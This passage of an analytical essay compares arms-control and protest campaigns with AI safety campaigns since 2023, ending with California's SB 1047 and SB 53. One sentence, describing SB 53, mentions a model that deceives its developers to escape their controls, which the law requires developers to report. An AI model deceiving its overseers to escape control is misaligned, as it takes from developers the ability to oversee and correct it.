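Horowitz and Macdonald published their forecast a week before that meeting. They credited the landmine campaign's success to strong leadership, publicity, a good legal argument and access to governments through the UN, and they thought the new campaign had much the same strengths. They still expected a ban to be harder to win, for three reasons:

- **Unclear definition.** States had agreed to ban landmines before they settled exactly what a landmine was. Autonomous weapons were such a broad category that governments would almost certainly want a definition first.
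- **Possible high military value.** Autonomous weapons might stop swarms of missiles, react faster than people and keep working when radio links failed. Horowitz and Macdonald thought this was potentially the most important difference, because the major powers had mostly stopped relying on mines by the 1990s.
- **No visible victims.** Photographs of people maimed by mines had shamed governments into acting, but campaigners had no such pictures of autonomous weapons.

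Crootof argued in 2015 that the weapons were uniquely effective where a human could not survive or react in time. Breaches would also be hard to detect, because autonomy is hidden inside the machine. Crootof still hoped for a framework treaty with separate protocols, such as on accountability and proliferation, while Watts expected no specific rules in the near future.

Scharre suggested in his 2018 book *Army of None* that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be more feasible than a ban on all autonomous weapons, because armies have more need for machines that attack vehicles and missiles. Lamberth and Scharre later compared AI to electricity and considered a ban on all military AI unworkable, but they thought states might prohibit particular uses if they could check on one another. One of their proposals was to regulate features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's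 size, weight and payload.

### Drones in Ukraine and votes in New York

The war in Ukraine gave armies a strong reason to want more autonomy. Both sides came to rely on cheap drones and learned to jam the radio links that pilots need. Engineers responded with software that could follow a target after the link failed, a use Horowitz and Macdonald had foreseen. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

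Most of these drones still attack targets that a person has chosen. Activists say that armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Meanwhile, campaigners and sympathetic governments narrowed their demands. In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. Many governments came to support a treaty along these lines.

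They also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later it voted 166 to 3 for consultations in New York. These resolutions are not legally binding. The United States voted for both but opposed the next one in 2025, after President Trump returned to office.

In Geneva in 2023, governments told the expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), meaning without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

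### The November 2026 decision

Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries asked the convention's review conference, which opened on 16 November, to start negotiating rules. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Any decision needed consensus among the convention's 128 members.

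*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. Early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night its supporters were giving up one part after another to win over Russia and the United States. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still included an instruction for governments to "negotiate" and a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and the conference had dropped them by half past three.

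The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 and left its legal force open. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted such rules called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

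### How the predictions held up

The prediction about military value has held up best. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the governments most reluctant to accept binding rules were those that have the technology. The war in Ukraine also let armies measure a military advantage that had previously been only a possibility. However, Russia blocked even the conference's agenda on the first day, so its resistance may not have been only about these weapons.

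The voting rule also mattered, though it was not among the three reasons. Under the two-thirds rule that governments used for the landmine treaty, 86 of 128 votes would have been enough, and supporters of binding rules had about 100. They could probably have adopted a treaty, though without the main military powers. High military value explains why those powers would have stayed out, but the consensus rule prevented the other governments from adopting a treaty without them.

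The disputed definition was less of an obstacle than Horowitz and Macdonald expected. It took up years of discussion, but by 2025 the experts were using a description of the weapons quite close to the Pentagon's. In Løvold's account of the last night, delegates argued over whether the result would bind anyone, not over what "autonomous" meant. But a description is easier to agree on when it doesn't determine which weapons are banned. If governments negotiate a ban, they will have to decide which of their own drones it covers, and the dispute could return.

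The lack of visible victims has proved the weakest of the three reasons, since about 100 governments came to support binding rules without an equivalent of the landmine photographs. Autonomous weapons may have killed people by now, but nobody can tell from a wound whether a pilot or a program chose the target, whereas a surgeon can recognise a mine injury. Horowitz and Macdonald also treated casualties and military value as separate matters, but armies that use a weapon in war both produce victims who could help a campaign and learn how useful the weapon is.

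No ban exists, so the forecast was right overall. But Horowitz and Macdonald predicted only that a ban would be harder to achieve than the landmine treaty, and only a quick success would have proved them wrong. Watts made a riskier prediction, and ten years later states have not adopted any specific rules. Crootof's expectation that states might accept regulation cannot be judged until at least 2028. So far the signs are poor, since Russia would not accept a text that mentioned even "restrictions".

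The campaign also shows a limit of narrow scope. Its demand became much narrower after 2021 and attracted more governments, but it did not win over Russia or, in the end, the United States. A narrower demand can win over reluctant states only if it leaves out what they value, and a ban on machines that target people would still affect weapons that both armies in Ukraine might want to use against infantry.

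Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere, as the landmine campaigners did in 1996. If autonomous weapons become as cheap as the 2015 letter predicted, dozens of smaller states will be able to buy them, and a treaty could restrain those that join even if the military powers do not. But it would do little about the armies now developing the weapons.

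### Human control over nuclear weapons

A much narrower demand, that humans rather than AI should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, made faster progress. The United States, Britain and France committed to this in 2022. On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary included the same affirmation, Dawn reported. Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made such a statement before (the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)).

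Outsiders have almost no way to check this pledge, because they would have to inspect the software and procedures of a nuclear command centre, which are among the most secret things a government has. The demand should therefore have done badly, by the reasoning that explains the 1963 test ban.

Verification matters less for an agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, because neither government gains much by cheating. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A government that let software launch missiles in response to such a warning could start a nuclear war by mistake, and its own cities would be among the first destroyed. Each government therefore has good reason to keep humans in charge even if its rival does not.

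Most wartime restraint depends much more than the nuclear pledge does on each side being able to see what the other does. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

Automation could still appeal to a government that fears an enemy's first strike would kill its leaders. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could transmit launch orders after such a strike, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to approve them. The pledge would require such a government to give up a capability it might want, so the difficulty of checking compliance matters more.

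The statement was also easy to make because it needed the agreement of only two leaders, created no legal duty and matched existing American policy. The existing policy suggests that campaigners made little difference on the American side, although many had called for such pledges. The statement covers only the final decision. A president with ten minutes to respond may have to rely on an AI system's warning that missiles are coming, and would then have little more control than the operator who approves a target every ten seconds.

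### The Shenzhen understanding

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The results listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) include no pledge about human control.

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but it was oral. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work.

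AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. Taken literally, this would rule out a drone that picks its own target, and the two governments would be giving up something valuable. He also said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. This version would require them to give up almost nothing, because no general wants software to start a war.

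The second version would allow a general to order an offensive and then release a thousand drones to choose their own targets. It fits better with the United States' resistance to binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same week.

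## Which features separate the successes from the failures

Eight of the demands in this comparison predate the AI safety campaigns of 2023, and most of their outcomes are now known. These cases provide some evidence that narrow scope, low military value and easy verification help a demand succeed, but no evidence that low commercial value or a small number of parties does. Eight cases are too few to show which of these patterns are real without wider studies of protest and arms control.

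### Eight demands scored

Each feature scores "yes" if it should help the campaign, judged by what people knew when campaigners first pressed the demand.

- Scope is narrow if the demand is small and clearly bounded and leaves close substitutes allowed.
- Military value is low if no major armed force relied on the technology or expected to.
- Commercial value is low if no industry stood to lose an established or fast-growing product. Arms makers' sales count towards military value instead.
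- A demand is easy to verify if outsiders could detect a serious breach without entering the site.
- It has few parties if ten or fewer governments or organisations had to comply.

| Demand | Narrow scope | Low military value | Low commercial value | Easy to verify | Few parties | Adoption | Compliance | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End all nuclear tests | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | High | High |
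| Suspend gene-splicing experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | High | Ended as planned |
| Stop using CFCs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | High | High |
| Freeze nuclear arsenals | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | – | – |
| Ban blinding lasers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | High | High |
| Ban landmines | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | High among members | Partial |
| Stop GM crops in Europe | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | High | Partial |
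| Ban autonomous weapons | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | – | – |

The test ban fails on verification because in the late 1950s nobody could reliably detect small underground explosions. The ban on blinding lasers also fails on verification, because a soldier's injured eyes show that somebody used a laser but not whether its makers designed it to blind. The CFC scores are for the campaign's first demand, which concerned spray cans.

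If a partly adopted demand counts as half, decision-makers adopted 5.5 of the eight. The shares with and without each feature are as follows.

| Feature | Adopted with it | Adopted without it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1.5 of 4 (38%) |
| Low military value | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1.5 of 4 (38%) |
| Easy to verify | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2.5 of 5 (50%) |
| Low commercial value | 3.5 of 6 (58%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
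| Few parties | 0.5 of 2 (25%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

Demands succeeded more often when they threatened a valuable product or involved many parties, the opposite of what one would expect. The only two demands with few parties concerned nuclear weapons, so the row for number of parties compares nuclear weapons with everything else. The two demands that threatened a valuable product concerned spray cans and crops, which no army needed. These results therefore don't show that a campaign should look for a profitable industry with hundreds of firms.

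Narrow scope and low military value have identical results because they usually occur together, with the same score in six of the eight cases. The exceptions are landmines, where the demand was narrow but militaries valued the weapon, and GM crops, where the demand was broad but the technology had no military value. Both demands succeeded, so the table can't show which feature matters more. The test ban, the freeze and the ban on autonomous weapons were all broad, hard to verify and aimed at something militaries valued, and any one of these features could explain their poor results.

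### How easily the numbers change

Adding one case, the American campaign against GM crops, leaves narrow scope as the only one of the three features with a 100 per cent adoption rate. The campaign's demand was broad and threatened a valuable product, and it failed even though it would have sacrificed no military advantage and compliance would have been easy to verify. Including this case lowers the adoption rate from 100 to 80 per cent for demands with low military value and from 100 to 75 per cent for those that are easy to verify.

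Removing a single case also changes which feature looks like the best predictor in the table. Without landmines, the adoption rate for demands with high military value falls from 38 to 17 per cent, and military value looks like the best predictor. Without GM crops, scope does.

Some of the scores are open to dispute. If the ICRC's study was right that landmines had little military value, then all five demands to restrain technologies of low military value were adopted, compared with 17 per cent of the rest. A critic could also call the landmine ban broad, since nearly every army had to destroy its stocks. In that case, half of the broad demands were adopted. Scoring the test ban as two demands strengthens the evidence that verifiability matters, because the treaty in force covers only tests above ground, the ones that were easy to detect. On that scoring, all four easily verified demands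 were adopted, compared with two of the other five.

Chance could also produce a table like this. If the test ban counts as a failure, five of the eight demands succeeded. There are 70 ways to pick four demands out of eight, and five of them contain only successes. So if scope had no influence, the four narrow demands would all succeed about 7 per cent of the time. If the test ban counts as a success, the figure is 21 per cent. With five features to try, it would not be surprising if at least one seemed to separate the successes from the failures by chance.

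### Comparisons within one campaign

Comparing different demands about the same technology gives better evidence, because more of the circumstances stay the same. Governments refused wider bans on blinding but accepted a ban on lasers designed to blind, and the nuclear powers gave up tests above ground but not underground. American regulators banned CFCs in most spray cans but not in refrigerators. Monsanto withdrew its GM potato, while GM soya and maize stayed on the American market.

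In all four comparisons, decision-makers gave up the part for which they had a close substitute. This is the strongest evidence that scope affects adoption, and it suggests that whether substitutes are available matters more than how many devices a demand covers. However, the part they gave up was sometimes easier to restrict for other reasons. Tests above ground, for example, were much easier to detect.

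The landmine campaign failed under a consensus rule, then succeeded under a two-thirds rule with almost the same demand. The voting rule is not one of the five scored features, but it probably also decided the outcome of the talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026.

### Gamson's 53 protest groups

Sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) was one of the first attempts to compare protest groups systematically. It covered a representative sample of 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. Gamson asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. About half the groups won such advantages. A group could win them without being accepted, which Gamson called preemption. This outcome resembles indirect success.

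*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994), a review of this research, reports that groups with a single issue did better than groups with several. Centralised groups that avoided internal splits also did well. Critics objected that Gamson compared only two variables at a time, that trade unions made up much of the sample, and that one group's success might depend on another's. The last objection also applies to technology campaigns. For example, the campaigns against landmines and autonomous weapons shared leaders, so their outcomes are not independent.

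Gamson published his data, so other researchers could test his results. Steedly and Foley (1979) analysed many variables at once and found that not trying to displace the opponent was the best predictor of success. Having specific, limited goals and more allies also helped. Frey and colleagues (1992) again found that groups did better if they avoided infighting and did not try to displace their opponents. But Goldstone (1980) concluded from a reanalysis that organisation and tactics made no difference, and that groups succeeded when the whole country was in crisis.

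The studies that found an advantage for limited goals support the idea that narrow scope helps, but they all used much the same 53 groups, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be. Experts who answered Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) also named infighting and unclear political objectives as the main internal threats to a movement, though their opinions may partly come from the same research. A clear objective can still be very broad, as the freeze campaign's was.

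If crises determine when protest succeeds, as Goldstone's result suggests, a campaign with a well-designed demand may fail for years and then win quickly after a disaster. The ozone hole and BSE both fit this account. The features of a demand might still affect what a campaign wins during a crisis, even if they don't affect when the crisis comes.

### The catalogue of arms control attempts

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and give an outcome for 41 of them. If "generally successful" counts as success, 25 of the 41 (61 per cent) succeeded. Six failed, and the other ten had mixed results, lasted only a short time, collapsed after the Cold War or became obsolete.

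The catalogue records why states wanted each rule, though it does not score each weapon's military value. Ten rules with known outcomes aimed only to prevent unnecessary suffering, and eight of them succeeded. These mostly dealt with weapons such as poisoned bullets and saw-backed bayonets, which make wounds worse without winning battles. Another eight aimed only to reduce civilian casualties, but just two of those succeeded, the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The other six concerned bombing from the air, submarines, incendiary weapons and an earlier set of limits on mines.

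This contrast is good evidence that military value matters, since aircraft and submarines could win wars. But four of the six failed rules about civilians limited how armies used a weapon rather than banning it, so the form of the rule may explain part of the difference.

Somebody adopted nearly all the rules in the catalogue, so it can show much more about compliance than about adoption. It omits the nuclear freeze, for instance. Scharre and Lamberth also score fairly generously, counting the ban on biological weapons as generally successful despite the huge secret Soviet programme.

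The catalogue dates from October 2022, and two of its successes have since weakened. New START has expired, and five states have left the landmine treaty. Counting neither as a success lowers the share of successes from 61 to 56 per cent.

### Nuclear power and the question of profit

Weapons treaties provide little evidence about commercial value. The research group AI Impacts looked for such evidence in technologies that somebody seemed to have a strong reason to use but did not. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly.

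The forgone benefits were very large. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the lost value of geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, and that of nuclear power at $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year. Challenge trials might have saved between 100,000 and a million lives during the pandemic by speeding up COVID-19 vaccines, but the first one for the disease took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

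It is less clear that anybody gave up a profit. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* treats this as the main reason for doubt. Faster vaccines would have helped the world, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more from them. A technology's benefit to society is therefore a poor measure of how hard companies will fight for it.

German nuclear power is a better test, because the companies did stand to earn the money. The Green party grew out of the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s, joined a coalition government in 1998 and secured a slow phase-out. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the reactors. Harrison reports that the extension was worth about €73 billion in extra profits. A few months later, reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down. Huge protests followed, the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections,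 and Merkel reversed course. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, during an energy crisis.

The German demand had several advantages despite the money at stake. Only one government and four main companies had to comply, nobody can hide a working nuclear power station, and Germany could get electricity from other sources. Adding this case to the eight in the table would raise the adoption rate for demands with few parties from 25 to 50 per cent, another sign that the row is weak evidence.

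Nuclear power also shows how a restriction can reinforce itself. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity made new plants cheaper by a roughly constant fraction. Then regulation and public opposition slowed construction, so builders learned less and plants stayed expensive. AI Impacts estimates that safety rules raised American construction costs tenfold. High costs made it easier to do without new plants. But a restriction that reinforces itself can still be repealed, as Belgium's nuclear phase-out law was in May 2025, after the war in Ukraine had made energy supplies less secure.

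The AI Impacts studies show that a valuable technology can be restrained, at least for several decades, but they can't show how often one goes unrestrained, because AI Impacts looked only for cases of restraint.

### How much difference protest made

The features of a demand matter less to campaigners if the restraint would have come without a campaign. Harrison gives the widest set of estimates of how much difference campaigns made, in percentage points.

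| Outcome | Estimated influence of protest |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Suspension of Harvard's geoengineering flight | 30–60 |
| European halt on approving GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of a British geoengineering test | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear power phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
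| Nuclear treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden dropping its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter ozone treaty, 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison at first calculated influence as 100 per cent minus the probability that the restraint would have happened without protest. Jobst Heitzig objected in a comment that this treats the outcome as certain once people protest. If a ban had a 60 per cent chance without protest and a 70 per cent chance with it, the original formula would give protest 40 points of influence, when the true figure is 10. Harrison accepted the point and changed the formula, but may not have re-estimated every range, so some may still be too high.

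The ranking of the estimates is probably more reliable than their exact values. The highest estimates are for decisions by a university or by governments facing their own voters, while treaties and nuclear weapons programmes are mostly at the bottom. This agrees with the finding that protest has the most effect early in lawmaking.

All eleven outcomes are restraints that happened, so their average would overstate what a typical protest achieves. Amenta and colleagues report that some researchers credit social movements with most important political change, while others think they rarely have much influence. Most of the evidence comes from case studies of the largest movements, which cannot show which view is right.

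### The campaigns that are missing

Failed campaigns attract little research. Kolb notes in *Protest and Opportunities* that studies of the movement against nuclear energy usually cover countries where it was strong, such as France, Germany and the United States, and much less often include Belgium, Canada or Japan, where it was weak. This makes it almost impossible to tell whether a movement's strength affects the result.

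Many possible campaigns never start. *Movement Emergence and Success* examined 20 communities facing risky projects, where past research would have predicted plenty of conflict. Only one produced an opposition movement, which was short-lived. That community accounted for 24 of the 28 protests in the study.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 narrow demands succeed and 10 out of 100 broad ones do, and that historians write about every success but only one failure in ten. A reader would then find 28 narrow demands, 71 per cent of them successful, and 19 broad ones, 53 per cent of them successful. Narrow demands would still look better, but both kinds would seem far more likely to succeed than they are. Decision-makers adopted 69 per cent of the eight demands in the table, but the rate for all campaigns is almost certainly much lower.

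Campaigners also choose what to ask for. The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied this in *"Lost" Causes* (2014), partly through focus groups with staff of human rights and humanitarian organisations. A few large organisations act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups follow their lead, and an issue they decline usually gets nowhere. Carpenter found that the gatekeepers consider how winnable a cause looks and how it fits their existing work and partnerships, as well as how much harm the problem does. For example, they joined campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions but mostly left depleted uranium ammunition to smaller groups.

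This filtering can distort a comparison of narrow and broad demands in either direction. If gatekeepers take up narrow demands mainly when governments are already willing to act, narrow scope will look more helpful than it is. But if campaigners risk a broad demand only when they have exceptional public support, as the freeze campaign did, broad demands will look more achievable than they usually are.

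Researchers who know the result may also misjudge how valuable a technology was. Harrison notes that when a state gives up an important technology, people later tend to assume it was never viable. The score also depends on the date used. Someone who scored the commercial value of CFCs as of 1986, when DuPont could see a profit in replacing them, would count the ozone campaign as an easy win.

More studies of the same famous case do not solve these problems. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. Several acknowledge that they reason from a single case, with a biased historical record and no way to see what would have happened otherwise. Hatz thinks such comparisons are still useful for learning what does not work. A single failure can show that a condition is not enough for success.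 The freeze, for example, failed even though it had two parties and the support of most Americans.

### Adoption, compliance and durability

Narrow scope has the strongest evidence of an effect on adoption. The pattern holds when the American GM campaign is added to the table, it fits the comparisons within campaigns, and most of the reanalyses of Gamson's data support it. Low military value has nearly as much support, and the two overlap, because an army loses less when a demand leaves it good substitutes. The evidence that verifiability helps adoption is weaker, since governments accepted the laser ban and the gene-splicing pause without any means of inspection. The number of parties that can block the decision seems to matter for adoption, rather than the total number of parties.

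Compliance depends on different features. The table can't show which ones, because compliance was high with every rule that decision-makers adopted. In the weapons catalogue, the clearest breakdowns came in wartime, when militaries broke the rules on gas, bombing and submarines because they expected a large advantage. Verifiability matters most when a country stands to gain from cheating, as the Soviet Union thought it did with biological weapons. Where cheating brings little gain, compliance can be good without formal checks. Scharre and Lamberth list the 1899 ban on expanding bullets among several successful rules that never had a verification system.

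Having many parties also makes compliance harder to secure than adoption, since one person can break a rule alone, as He Jiankui did. However, self-interest can keep a large group compliant. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. Only nine have them today, partly because most members of the 1970 treaty against their spread are safer if their neighbours don't have them either. North Korea is the only state to have left the treaty.

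Whether a restraint will last is the hardest outcome to predict from a demand's original features, because those features can change. The threat from Russia raised the military value of mines, and gene editing made Europe's rules on modified crops harder to verify. The change helped the rule on CFCs, because the chemical companies came to profit from the replacements.

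## What AI safety campaigns have won and lost since 2023

AI safety campaigners have won none of their broad demands since 2023, but legislators have adopted several narrower ones. No leading laboratory paused training when campaigners asked, and no government has prohibited superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. But California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make the largest developers explain how they manage severe risks.

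| Demand | Addressee | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months (March 2023) | AI laboratories or, failing that, governments | No leading laboratory paused |
| Halt development of the most capable AI by treaty (PauseAI, from 2023) | Governments | No treaty |
| Assess and report severe risks from general-purpose models | European Union | Duties began in August 2025 |
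| Take reasonable care with the largest models and withhold dangerous ones (SB 1047, 2024) | California | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Publish and follow safety frameworks (SB 53, 2025) | California | Governor signed it in September 2025 |
| Similar duties in New York (RAISE Act, 2025) | New York | Governor signed it in December 2025, with changes |
| Outlaw sexual deepfakes | Legislatures | US federal law of May 2025, and laws elsewhere |
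| Refuse or pause new data centres | Local councils | Some refusals and temporary halts |
| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support (October 2025) | None named | No prohibition |
| Adopt 34 "pro-human" principles (March 2026) | Policymakers and company executives | Organisers still collecting signatures |

### The broad demands

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. It proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the pause to write shared rules to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

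Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) presented the pause as a narrow demand that concerned very few developers and left products already on the market alone. But those developers would have had to give up what they valued most, the chance to build the next leading model before their rivals. They also had no way to know whether a rival was training in secret. The letter called for a "verifiable" pause but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how to verify it.

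In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, launched a rival company, xAI, that July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter, so his statement is poor evidence that the letter changed OpenAI's plans.

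The letter may have succeeded indirectly. By November 2023 President Biden had signed an executive order that required developers to share some safety information, and Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models. However, Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the order and the institute to advocates working inside government. ChatGPT had also made AI a political subject months before the letter appeared. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

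The Future of Life Institute made a broader demand on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its one-sentence statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Signatures rose from about 15,000 on the first day to 134,015 by August 2026.

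The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The text was easy for such different people to sign partly because it did not name an enforcer or define how much agreement or public support would end the prohibition. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

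In March 2026 a coalition of religious groups, trade unions, conservatives and progressives published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that it contains 34 principles. One repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence. Others would require off-switches on powerful systems, make executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm, and deny AI legal personhood. The declaration had signatures from 908 people and 313 organisations by 5 December.

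Agreement on so many principles can be shallow. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, signed the declaration although he had set up a team there to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles and added eight policies of its own on work. In November the campaign group Ekō was still seeking a million signatures on its page *Pro Human Declaration*, and planned to then deliver the text to policymakers and executives.

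PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, has kept to one demand, a global halt to the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Its *Theory of Change* proposes two ways to achieve this. One is a treaty, for which it cites the bans on blinding lasers and CFCs as precedents. The other is a pause by Nvidia, TSMC or ASML. Nearly all the chips for training AI depend on these three companies: Nvidia designs them, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three paused, the whole industry would have to, but none has offered to do so.

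### California's two bills

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from California, where State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on frontier AI that both went to Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The table compares the vetoed text, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

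| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 computing operations and $100 million in training costs, plus some modified versions | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
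| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down before training starts | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk of harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; mostly for incidents that have caused harm |
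| Cloud companies | Must check customers who buy enough computing power to train such a model | No requirement |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing state emergency office receives reports |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors who work on critical risks | Employees who work on critical risks |

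Suppose a company's tests show that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. SB 1047 would have barred the company from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its assessment and follow a framework that it writes itself. The company can change that framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

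The penalties also differ greatly. For a model trained with $500 million worth of computing power, a first violation of SB 1047 that caused harm could have cost the developer $50 million. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

SB 53 did add a duty for large developers to regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt.

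Legislators further weakened Wiener's second bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes they made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped outside audits that would have started in 2030, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

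These changes reduced the opposition. OpenAI and Meta had opposed SB 1047, as had Google DeepMind, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Anthropic had cautiously supported SB 1047, then became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Meta called the new law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists eight opponents, all trade or business associations. Google and Meta belong to some of these associations, so the companies may have let others object for them.

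Newsom's main public reason for vetoing SB 1047 does not explain why he signed SB 53. In the veto message quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations. Newsom had also wanted rules based on evidence, and experts he appointed after the veto recommended transparency rules in June 2025. Their report gave him a reason to sign, but SB 53 was also much cheaper for companies to obey.

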